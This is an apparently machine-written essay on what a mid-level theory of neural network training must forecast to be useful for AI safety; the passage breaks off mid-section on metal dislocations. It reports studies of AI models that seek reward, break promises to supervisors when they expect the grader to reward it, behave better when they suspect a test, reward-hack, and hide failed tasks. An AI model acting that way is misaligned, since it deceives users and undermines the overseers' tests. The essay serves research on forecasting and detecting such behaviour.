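# What an intermediate-level theory of neural network training must predict to be useful for AI safety

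## What an intermediate-level theory of training is

An intermediate-level theory of training describes how a neural network changes as it learns, using a modest number of measured quantities and rules for how those quantities change. It is less detailed than a description of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, of which a large language model has billions. It is more detailed than the loss, a single number for how badly the network does at its training task. Nobody has a complete theory of this kind for any large model, but pieces of one exist. They interest people who work on AI safety, who want to know what a training run will do to a model before they pay for the run and before anyone uses the result.

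A laboratory might plan to train a working chat model further on mathematics and programming problems. The staff don't intend to teach the model to mislead people, but they want to know whether it will deceive users more often after this training, and by roughly how much.

### The stages of training

Training a language model begins with *pretraining*. The model reads an enormous amount of text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. After every batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of example answers, which teaches the model to answer questions. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the model writes its own answers. A program, a person or another model gives each answer a numerical *reward*, and the algorithm adjusts the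 weights to make high-reward answers more probable. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during training. The laboratory must base its forecast on the checkpoint it saved after SFT, because that is all it has before the RL run.

One common RL method for language models is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes eight answers to an arithmetic question and two are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. Many versions then divide these differences by the spread of rewards within the group. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong,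 every reward equals the average and the question has no effect.

Such a step can change behaviour that the reward does not depend on. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model of half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic, with 16 new questions at each of 100 updates and eight answers to each question. Except in a control group, every prompt included a suggestion from "another person", which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Even so, the models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate evaluation. The experiment is tiny compared with a commercial training run, and following a bad hint is far from deceit. But the result resembles what the laboratory worries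 about, because a behaviour nobody asked for became common by occurring alongside what the grader rewarded.

### Why the weights and the loss do not settle the question

In its simplest form the rule that changes the weights fits on one line:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the full list of weights at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that most sciences have to infer the equations of motion of the thing they study, while in deep learning the equations are known from the start, and anyone with access can record every weight and gradient. They argue that training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because it is hidden.

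An exact equation therefore doesn't help the laboratory forecast the result of training. No known shortcut solves it for a large network, so getting the thousandth set of weights means computing the 999 before it, which amounts to doing the training run. The staff would then have a list of billions of numbers, none of them labeled with a behavior such as deception.

The loss has the opposite problem of leaving out too much. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) distinguishes two gaps. Two models can reach the same loss by different internal means, and two models that behave identically on the training data can still behave differently once people use them. Average reward, which RL teams usually watch, has the same weakness. In the arithmetic experiment, if suggestions are right nine times in ten, a model that copies every suggestion earns an average reward of 0.9, and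 so does a model that ignores suggestions and gets nine sums in ten right.

### What a gas has to do with it

Physics faced a similar problem with gases. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a full description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. For a gas that is not too dense, physicists instead relate pressure P, volume V, temperature T and the amount of gas n by PV = nRT, where R is a constant. Heating a sealed rigid canister from 300 to 330 kelvin raises the pressure by a tenth, however the individual molecules move. The post *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, which summarises a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, compares a network's list of weights to a list of molecular positions and argues that understanding the network requires quantities that play the role of pressure and temperature.

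Most of the vocabulary also comes from the gas example. *Coarse-graining* means replacing many fine details with a few summary quantities, as temperature replaces the separate speeds of the molecules. It works for a gas because of *scale separation*. Each molecule collides billions of times a second, far faster than a gauge's needle can move, so the needle responds only to averages.

An *observable* is any quantity that someone can measure. A *state variable* is a quantity whose present value, together with the other state variables and the outside conditions, is enough to predict what comes next. Pressure alone is not enough to predict how a gas will behave. Two canisters can have the same pressure while one holds a little hot gas and the other a lot of cool gas, and in a cold room their pressures will soon differ. Something similar could easily happen with models. Suppose two SFT checkpoints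 both mislead the user in 1% of sampled answers. In one, the misleading answers are scattered confusions. In the other, they come from a settled tendency that few of the test prompts trigger. The *prevalence* of the behaviour, meaning the fraction of sampled outputs that show it, is 1% in both, but the same RL run might leave it flat in one model and multiply it in the other. In that case, prevalence is an observable, but a forecast would need other variables too.

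The last term is *closure*. To predict how a hot canister cools, one needs the rate at which heat leaks through its wall, and that depends on more collisions than anyone can follow. The usual way out is to assume that the leak is proportional to the difference between the canister's temperature and the room's:

dT/dt = −k (T − T_room)

Once k is measured, everything on the right is either known or tracked, so the equation can predict later values without further measurement. The assumption that made this possible is called the closure. An equation for deception during RL would also need a closure, because the change in prevalence at each step depends on how much more reward deceptive answers earn than honest ones, and that gap shifts as the model changes. A forecaster could assume that the gap keeps the value it had at the SFT checkpoint. This closure is crude, and its accuracy limits the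 accuracy of the forecast.

### Two ladders

A gas needs only two levels of description, but a metal needs more, which makes metals a closer model for networks. The atoms of a metal sit in a regular lattice with line defects called dislocations, where planes of atoms have slipped. Metals bend permanently mostly because these dislocations move. The lattice is also divided into grains, regions in which the rows of atoms all point the same way, with boundaries where differently oriented grains meet. Above the grains is the finished part that people have to rely on, such as a beam or turbine blade. Each level has its own measurements, and a similar set of levels for networks might look like this.

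| Level in a metal | What engineers measure | Proposed level in a network | What researchers could measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Positions and forces between neighbours | Weights | The value of each weight |
| Line defects | Length of dislocation per unit volume | Internal features | How often, and how strongly, a feature is active |
| Grains | Size and orientation | Behaviour frequencies | Prevalence in sampled answers |
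| Component | Load at which the part bends or cracks | Harm in use | Harmful incidents per million conversations |

A *feature* here means a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a person's name or a mistake in a proof.

The network half of the table is a proposal. The levels in the metal half differ in physical size by large factors, which is much of the reason why averages from one level can be used at the next. Networks have no comparable measure of size. A feature may depend on very many weights, a weight may contribute to many features, and researchers still disagree about what counts as a feature. The top level has another problem, because the harm a model does depends on who uses it and for what, which can't be measured from the network alone. The network levels are therefore best read as a list of places to look for state variables,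 and researchers still have to test each step upward.

### Earlier comparisons with engineering and materials

Hoogland compares AI safety today to steam-engine safety before thermodynamics. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet at Norwich and killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron in place of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests before use. Thermodynamics and the kinetic theory of gases came decades later and explained why the engines behaved as they did. Hoogland likens guardrails to the valves and tests for dangerous capabilities to the pressure tests, and argues that such measures will not be enough on their own as AI systems grow more powerful. But the committee could recommend practical remedies before the theory existed, so the history supports good testing now as much as good theory later.

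Hoogland's talk also makes a more ambitious comparison, to materials design. Physicists can sometimes start from a list of properties they want in a material and work back to a recipe of ingredients, temperatures and pressures. Hoogland hopes developers will similarly be able to choose training data to produce specified capabilities and values in a model. The mathematics behind this hope, singular learning theory, relates a network's behaviour to the geometry of its loss. Researchers treat training as an idealised statistical process, then check whether the resulting predictions hold in real networks. The talk does not cover RL, which is the subject of the laboratory's question.

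Simon and colleagues, who also look to physics, call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" and compare it with the branches of mechanics that describe matter through summary statistics. One of their requirements is that the theory include the conditions under which it stops working, as the theories of physics do.

Others have gone to crystals. *Crystals in NNs* likens the sudden appearance of an ability during training to the first seed of a crystal in a cooling liquid. The physics is simple enough to write out. A round seed of radius r gains energy in proportion to its volume and pays a cost in proportion to its surface:

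ΔG(r) = −(4/3)πr³ g + 4πr² γ

where g is the gain per unit volume and γ the cost per unit area. The sum rises until r = 2γ/g and falls after that, so smaller seeds tend to dissolve and larger ones to grow. If learning works like this, long plateaus followed by abrupt gains are just what one would expect, and so is wide variation in timing between runs, since the first viable seed arrives by chance. Precipitation gives much the same picture. Mix solutions of silver nitrate and table salt, and tiny solid clusters form, grow quickly, then slowly rearrange, which resembles accounts of training in which rough internal circuits appear, strengthen and get tidied up.

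A comparison becomes a method when it identifies something measurable at one checkpoint and gives a rule for calculating a value at a later one. The crystal and precipitation pictures are still analogies. In a real melt, g and γ have values that give a critical radius, which an experiment can contradict. For networks, *Crystals in NNs* matches the surface term to the geometry of the loss but does not yet give it a value, and a seed in a network has no agreed radius. The post describes itself as exploratory and meant mainly as inspiration. Soubki and colleagues come closer to a method, since they compare calculated changes in a behaviour with measured ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is also closer. It offers a formal account of the pressures that make some traits more common during RL, with measurements that researchers can use to compare and test the qualitative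 arguments that now dominate the subject.

### The case for the middle level

One alternative to an intermediate-level theory is full mechanistic explanation, which means taking the network apart until its computations can be read like a program. From the beginning, researchers hoped this would help them foresee safety problems in powerful models "that have not yet been built", a phrase from a founding paper of the field quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026).

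Two of the leading teams have since moved away from the complete version of this programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could attack directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. That team had long aimed to understand networks' mechanisms fully by splitting networks into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more of its effort to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models "at different levels of abstraction". Lindsey lists several needs, including anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment in future, which is very nearly the laboratory's question. The list is evidence of what practitioners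 need, but it doesn't show that an intermediate-level theory will work, and Lindsey doesn't claim that it does.

Meanwhile, the older programme has had promising results. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of the neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B, a model of about 32 billion weights, have one main function, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it is right, the laboratory could read its SFT checkpoint neuron by neuron, but it would still need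 a rule for what several thousand RL updates do to those neurons. Legible neurons would provide better candidates for the second rung of the ladder, so the older programme's success would help a middle-level theory even though the two are rivals.

The other rival is to skip theory, train the model and test it. Tests measure the behaviour people care about, and a laboratory can run them on early checkpoints and stop if the results are bad. The research round-up *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june* reports that replaying production conversations and simulating deployment measure misbehaviour more accurately. But it also reports that training data describing how evaluations work led models to score safer on benchmarks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe an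 audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6. They found cases where the model's internal activity indicated a belief that it was being evaluated, but its written output did not mention this. Reading the output may also catch less over time. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Stopping training early and extrapolating is also a forecast, but its rule is unstated. Relying on a result from someone else's run is even riskier. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated, on the open model Olmo 3, an experiment in which Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that RL made a model more inclined to please its grader. The effect did not appear. The models may have differed at the start, or the training may have differed. A laboratory would need a theory with the right state variables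 to tell which difference mattered, and so which of the two results its own run will resemble.

An intermediate-level theory still gets its prevalence figures from tests, and a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will distort them. A commenter on *Deep neural networks are not opaque* raised a version of this problem. If a model said that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, the commenter asked, would the textbook's theory show whether it was mistaken or playing dumb? The post's author conceded the point. That theory covers topics such as how to scale learning rates and how deep a network should be for its width, and it could be right about all of them without answering the commenter's question. To be useful to the laboratory, a theory must track at least one quantity that differs between an honest model and one that only looks honest under test.

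## Deciding what the theory has to forecast

The laboratory wants to know whether further training on mathematics and programming will make its model deceive users more often. That question is too vague for any forecast to be right or wrong. "Deceive" could cover a bluff in poker as well as a false report about a failed task, and "more often" leaves unclear whether a rise from 0.2% to 0.3% of answers matters. Steel buyers avoid this problem by ordering to a grade. Steel of the European grade S275, in pieces up to 16 millimetres thick, must carry a stress of at least 275 megapascals before it begins to bend permanently, and a standard test measures this.

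A forecast of training needs a named behaviour, a set of prompts on which to look for it, and a person or method to judge the answers. Someone also has to decide what the forecaster may use, how far ahead the forecast must come, how wrong it may be, and which decision depends on it. A laboratory can decide to start a run, alter its reward or data, stop it early, or release the resulting model. A forecast that could not change any of these decisions isn't yet useful for safety, though it may still be interesting.

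### Six kinds of forecast

| What to forecast | Information at forecast time | Lead time | Error range to aim for | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common a named behaviour will be | SFT checkpoint, reward, training prompts | The whole run | A factor of two | Start |
| When it will appear | The same, plus measurements at early checkpoints | Hundreds of updates | The interval between saved checkpoints | Stop |
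| How tests will differ from real use | Test results, and real conversations with an earlier model | Weeks before release | A factor of two in the ratio of the two rates | Release |
| How behaviour will respond to a changed reward or dataset | Starting checkpoint and both versions of the reward or data | The whole run | Right direction, and an error smaller than the change | Alter |
| Which motive lies behind good behaviour | A checkpoint, and experiments that change what the model believes | Part of a run | Small enough to separate the rates that rival motives imply | Alter or stop |
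| How often the worst cases will occur | Final model and expected number of uses | Weeks before release | An upper limit good to a factor of ten | Release |

The error ranges are rough targets. The error only needs to be smaller than the distance between the forecast and the value at which the decision would change. If the forecast is 0.01% and the limit is 1%, an error of a factor of ten would not change the decision.

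Prevalence is the easiest of the six to define. For the laboratory, it could be the share of failed coding tasks in a fixed set that the model reports as successes after 3,000 RL updates. A useful forecast would be "0.25%, and very probably between 0.12% and 0.5%". "It will probably rise" is little help, because a small rise and a large one call for different decisions.

Timing matters because a problem that appears at update 500 of 3,000 can be caught after far less training than one that appears at update 2,900. Reasoning models, for example, write out their working before they answer, and people can monitor it for signs of trouble. During RL, this working sometimes drifts into odd or apparently nonsensical language. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check each answer. Koller proves that this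 kind of training permits unlimited drift, while SFT does not. In experiments, the drift arose when tasks required behaviour that nobody could already elicit from the base model. A laboratory could estimate this in advance by sampling many of the base model's answers to the training problems. It would then know which runs to watch, but not at which update to expect drift. Koller also proves that nobody can limit the drift without limiting expected reward, so the laboratory would have to decide how to trade one against the other, preferably before paying for the run.

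Extrapolating from earlier training stages can give badly wrong forecasts, even about whether a behaviour will become more or less common. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* used 444 safety prompts, with eight answers to each, to measure how often Olmo 3.1, an open model from the research institute Ai2, mentions in its reasoning that it may be facing a test. The rate was about 1.2% at the end of pretraining. It was far higher during SFT, then fell sharply after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. It rose again by about half on average over ten RL checkpoints, from update 50 to update 2,300.

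The same remarks also matter when comparing tests with real use. In an earlier study that the Olmo work builds on, the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that 3–6% of answers mentioned a possible test, and that refusals of harmful requests were 3 to 18 percentage points more common in those answers than in the rest. If the mention caused all of the extra refusals, it would raise the measured refusal rate by at most 0.06 × 18, or about one percentage point. That difference is small if a model refuses half of such requests, but large if it is supposed to refuse 99.5% of them. The calculation also leaves out cases where a model responds to signs of a test without mentioning them. The theory therefore has to forecast the ratio between the rates in tests and in real use, and the laboratory needs some real conversations, even if only with an older model, to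 estimate it.

### Forecasting the effect of a changed dataset

A laboratory can read a changed dataset before training on it, and researchers have had some success in forecasting the effects from the data. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted how DPO would change the values that the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 expresses, without doing any training. They took the difference in the model's internal activity between the answers in each DPO pair and measured how closely it aligned with each value. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the measured changes, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. That is impressive for a method that needs only the dataset and the starting model, but rank correlation measures only order, and a laboratory that must keep a change within a limit also needs to predict its size. Ai2 describes related work in which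 Goodfire predicted behavioural changes from Olmo's data, traced unwanted behaviour to individual examples and tested targeted fixes.

Counting examples is much less reliable. In the data behind Olmo's test-awareness, 21% of the SFT answers mentioned a possible test. In the DPO pairs, 8% of the preferred answers did so and only 1.6% of the rejected ones. These remarks became rarer after DPO, even though DPO pushes a model toward the preferred answers. The post's explanation is that 8% is still lower than the 21% the model had learned from. A commenter replied that in a simple model of DPO only the difference between preferred and rejected answers matters, which would leave the fall unexplained. Either way, a forecast based on the pairs would have wrongly predicted a rise.

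Removing bad examples can also fail to remove a trait. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied traits that a Gemini model had after SFT alone, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, these two traits remained when the prompts were dropped but disappeared when the prompts were kept and a different model wrote the example answers. Something in the style or content of the original answers must carry the trait, but Engels and Nanda do not yet know what. The number of visibly bad examples is therefore a poor state variable for forecasting such traits.

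### Why good training performance leaves behaviour open

All six forecasts are harder because a model's score in training doesn't determine its behaviour elsewhere. In a well-known example, a game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right. While the coin stayed there, an agent that had learned to seek the coin would have scored the same.

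*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) gives the general argument behind the two gaps that Hoogland distinguishes. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, and some of these compute their answers in essentially different ways. The paper concludes that people have to study the structure a model has learned to know what it will do in a new situation, because performance on the training set and on tests is not enough.

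Their second argument is more surprising. Even if the intended solution fits the data best, training may settle on a simpler solution that fits slightly worse. They show this for Bayesian learning, an idealised process that assigns each region of possible weights a probability given the data. Compare a simple solution, with loss ℓₛ and complexity λₛ, to a complex one with loss ℓ꜀ and complexity λ꜀. After n training examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

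log(odds of simple over complex) ≈ n(ℓ꜀ − ℓₛ) + (λ꜀ − λₛ) log n

If the complex solution fits better, the first term is negative and grows in proportion to n. The second term is positive and grows only as log n, so the complex solution eventually becomes more probable, but this can take many examples. Suppose the losses differ by 0.001 per example and the complexities by 10. The simple solution then stays more probable until n/log n reaches 10,000, at about 117,000 examples. If the simple solution is "say what the grader likes" and the complex one is "be honest, with all the exceptions people recognise", a laboratory could have good data and still end up with the first.

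Real training isn't Bayesian, so whether it follows the same pattern has to be tested by experiment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point to an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on small networks learning a regression task. The networks first approached a simple solution, then moved to a more complex one. That matches the predicted order, although here the simple solution generalised and the complex one memorised the training tasks. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also acknowledge that RL is harder to treat, because the model's own answers become its training data.

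Broader tests will often separate the candidates, as moving the coin would have exposed the agent. It is harder to catch a model that works out what each test rewards and does that, because it can also score well on additional tests of the same kind. To catch such a model, a laboratory needs to know why it behaves well.

### Telling motives apart: the o3 checkpoints

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that is writing a program and notices that it could pass the tests by hard-coding the expected results. It reasons that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. A second model solves the problem properly without thinking about graders at all. Meinke calls the first model *reward-seeking*, meaning that it reasons about what would earn high reward and acts on that. Neither model has engaged in *reward-hacking*, which means earning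 high reward through actions the designers did not intend. The two models will behave differently when the first concludes that nobody is checking.

We can measure a motive only indirectly, through its consequences. If a model behaves well because it thinks a grader wants this, then changing its belief about the grader should change its behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI based on this idea. The experiment used four checkpoints, from early to late, of an RL run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

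To change a checkpoint's beliefs, the researchers trained it further on invented articles, memos and textbooks, using about 4,600 documents for each fictional world. They chose this over only stating the grader's wishes in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. The documents described what various parties preferred but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the model could not simply copy the behaviour.

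Their first version described one party at a time, and it failed. A model that read that the grader liked a certain style often inferred that users must like it too, so a change of style could mean either motive. The final version put two parties in conflict. One copy of the checkpoint learned that the grader wanted a feature f and the other party wanted its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the copies:

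grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f) − (rate of f when the other party wants f)

The other parties were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should influence few models, an imaginary European law. The features were coding style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Each checkpoint needed 36 separately trained copies, one for each combination of three features, six pairings of the four parties and two directions.

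The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, trended upward from the early to the late checkpoints against all three rivals. The rise was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. Gaps between pairs of other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that the later checkpoints were not simply better at learning from documents.

The honesty experiment bears most directly on the laboratory's question. The model must promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needs to finish its task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite. Højmark and colleagues ran the experiment on the early and late checkpoints, with about 300 samples for each rate.

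| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap | 16 points | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise more than twice as often as the early one when it believed the grader rewarded completion, but it was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test that plainly graded honesty would therefore have ranked the two checkpoints in the wrong order. A second evaluation, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern of small and large gaps.

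The difference between the two copies is more trustworthy than either percentage, because the documents themselves altered the model. At the early checkpoint, both versions of the documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty, so these percentages don't forecast how often o3 would lie.

There is also evidence that the method measures what it should. The team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified which party each version was trained to please, although on three other evaluations the user-pleasing version leaned slightly toward the grader. The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had separately trained to reward-hack. The average grader gap on one coding feature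 rose with this training from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

The gap cannot distinguish between some motives. A model may want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking, and *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that nobody can currently tell them apart in a real model. Højmark and colleagues also measured checkpoints that already existed, so their study provides a quantity to predict but no rule for how it grows. Given the 16-point gap at the early checkpoint, a theory would have to predict a gap of about 78 points at the late one. The team's summary for OpenAI's blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking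 during training, which would provide the data for such a rule.

### The Olmo 3 result

All the evidence that the gap grows during ordinary RL comes from that single o3 run. In the failed replication on Olmo 3, vigji compared checkpoints from before and after RLVR. vigji did this work during the ARENA 9.0 course and published it on 4 December 2026. The code, documents and outputs are public, so others can investigate why the replication failed.

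The type of reward probably doesn't explain it on its own. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* reports that Olmo's coding RL ran the model's programs against test cases and used a variant of GRPO. This is the sort of outcome-based training that Højmark and colleagues suspect of producing reward-seeking. It may matter more whether the model can cheat the tests. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did become misaligned during RL in which it learned to reward-hack. The standard run may have given the model fewer opportunities to do so.

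The starting points also differ. Olmo 3 went through SFT and DPO before RLVR, and its published versions have 7 or 32 billion weights. A smaller model may have only a vague concept of a grader, in which case documents about graders would have little effect. Olmo 3.1 mentions possible tests more often as RL proceeds, so it has some concept of evaluation, but suspecting a test is very different from trying to please the grader. Results also vary by model family. With the same documents and before any training in reward-hacking, gpt-oss-120b had a grader gap of 33 points and Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 2. Those documents were about OpenAI, whose leadership is less relevant to a model from another company.

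The measurement is also uncertain. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean a poor set-up as easily as an absence of reward-seeking. The usual remedy is a positive control, which here means deliberately training an Olmo model to please its grader and checking that the method detects it. After that, two RL runs from the same Olmo checkpoint, one with tests that the model can cheat and one without, would show whether the theory should include the opportunity to cheat among its training conditions. For now, the o3 result shows that a large rise in reward-seeking can accompany RL, and the Olmo result is a reason not to assume that it always does.

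### A problem found after training

The laboratory could skip the forecast and rely on testing the finished model. It might then complete the RL run, find more deception in its tests than its standards allow, and shelve the release.

The tests would have stopped a release, but only after the laboratory had paid for the training and could no longer start differently or stop early. A forecast of prevalence before the run, or of timing during it, would have come while those choices were still open. In a case like this, a forecast is valuable mostly because it would have saved or redirected the cost of training, though it also gives some protection against the tests missing the problem.

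### From tolerable harm to required accuracy

Suppose the laboratory expects people to run 200 million coding sessions a year with its finished model. In 1% of them, or 2 million, the model fails at the task and could hide the failure. Suppose also that one hidden failure in a hundred does serious damage, such as losing a customer's records, and that the laboratory will tolerate at most 100 such cases a year. If p is the share of failures that the model hides,

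expected serious cases = 200,000,000 × 0.01 × p × 0.01 = 20,000p

For this to stay at or below 100, p must be no more than 0.5%.

Now suppose the staff give the SFT checkpoint 10,000 tasks that it can't complete, and it hides 20 of the failures, a rate of 0.2%. Because of sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.12% to 0.31%, so the measured rate could be off by a factor of roughly 1.6. The theory predicts that RL will multiply the rate by 1.25, to 0.25%. The limit is twice that forecast, so the total error must be under a factor of two. If the sampling error and the theory's error are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the laboratory can start the run as long as the theory predicts the growth to within a factor of about 1.7.

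If the forecast were 0.4%, the total error would have to be below a factor of 1.25, and the error in the starting measurement alone is larger than that. The staff could test more tasks, alter the reward, or start the run and agree to measure again halfway. A forecast made halfway would cover less training and should be more accurate, but they would have paid for half the run by then.

The other numbers deserve as much suspicion as p. If one hidden failure in 33 does serious damage, rather than one in 100, the limit on p falls to about 0.17%, which the SFT checkpoint exceeds before RL begins. If the model hides failures twice as often in real use as in tests, the limit on the test result halves. When a laboratory knows the damage rate only to within a factor of three, a theory of training that forecast p perfectly, rather than to within a factor of two, would reduce the total error only from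 a factor of about 3.7 to 3. The laboratory's next effort should therefore go into finding out how often hidden failures do customers serious damage.

By the same arithmetic, the worst failures are much harder to rule out by testing. Suppose the staff fear that the model will disable a safety monitor, and will accept at most a one-in-ten chance that this happens at all in the year's 200 million sessions. The rate must then stay below about one in 2 billion sessions. If the true rate were 20 times that limit, a test of ten million sessions would still have a 90% chance of finding nothing.

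## How materials models choose their intermediate variables

Before the laboratory can calculate how often its model will hide a failed task after RL, it has to choose what to measure at the SFT checkpoint. Engineers make a similar choice when they predict how a metal part will respond to a load. Their early choices were often incomplete, and how each one failed is a useful guide to what could go wrong with a network.

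### Why strain does not fix stress

*Strain* is how far a piece of metal has stretched, as a fraction of its original length. *Stress* is the force it carries per unit of area. A copper wire stretched by 0.01% carries a stress of about 12 megapascals (MPa) and returns to its original length when the load is removed. In this elastic range, where loads are small, the current strain and temperature are enough to calculate the stress.

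A larger load leaves a permanent, or plastic, stretch. Suppose someone stretches a wire by 1% and holds it there, with the wire carrying about 50 MPa. They then stretch an identical wire by 1.04% and let go, and it springs back to about 1%. Both wires now have the same strain, but only the first is under stress, so an engineer calculating the stress also needs to know something about each wire's past.

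Horstemeyer and Bammann (2010), in *Historical review of internal state variable theory for inelasticity*, describe two ways to include the past. One is to write the stress as an integral over everything that has happened to the metal. The other is to add variables that describe its present internal condition, so that the past matters only through its effect on them. Coleman and Gurtin (1967), in *Thermodynamics with Internal State Variables*, gave this second approach its general mathematical form. For stress σ, strain ε, temperature T and internal variables a₁ to aₙ, a simple version is

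σ = σ(ε, T, a₁, …, aₙ)

daᵢ/dt = fᵢ(ε, T, a₁, …, aₙ)

The first equation gives the current stress, and the second gives how the internal variables change over time. Coleman and Gurtin also worked out which functions the second law of thermodynamics allows. Their theory does not specify which variables to use or how many, and Horstemeyer and Bammann report that researchers still disagreed about this more than forty years later.

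The permanent part of the strain is a natural first choice of variable for the two wires. It is 0.96% in the loaded wire and 1% in the other, and subtracting it from the total strain lets us calculate the right stress in both. But it doesn't determine how much load a wire can take before it stretches permanently again. If two wires have been stretched equally and one is then annealed (heated in a furnace), that wire becomes softer although its length hardly changes, so the heat must have altered something else inside the metal.

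### Dislocation density

When a metal deforms permanently, layers of atoms slide over one another, but each layer slips a part at a time. A *dislocation* is the line between the part of a layer that has slipped by one step and the part that hasn't. The slipped area grows as the line moves. *Dislocation density*, written ρ, is the total length of these lines per unit volume. At a density of 10¹⁴ per square metre (metres of line per cubic metre), each cubic millimetre of copper contains 100 kilometres of dislocation line, and annealing removes much of it.

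Dislocations obstruct one another. A moving line has to bow out through the gaps between other lines that cross its path, and narrower gaps require more stress. Since the typical gap is about 1/√ρ, the strength should rise with √ρ. The physicist G. I. Taylor proposed such a relation in 1934, and its usual form today is

τ = α G b √ρ

Here τ is the shear stress at which the metal deforms permanently, G is its stiffness in shear, b is the length of one slip step, and α is a number that people fit to experiments. For copper, with α = 0.3, G = 48 gigapascals, b = 0.256 nanometres and ρ = 10¹⁴ per square metre,

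τ = 0.3 × (48 × 10⁹) × (0.256 × 10⁻⁹) × 10⁷ ≈ 37 MPa

One number replaces the positions of 100 kilometres of tangled dislocation line per cubic millimetre. *Dislocation evolution during plastic deformation* (2014) reports that many experiments support the relation in metals with several different crystal structures, as long as interactions between dislocations alone control the strength.

The Taylor relation gives the strength only for a known density. A forecast also needs a rule for how the density changes as the metal deforms. The usual rule is the Kocks–Mecking equation, in which γ is the permanent shear strain:

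dρ/dγ = k₁√ρ − k₂ρ

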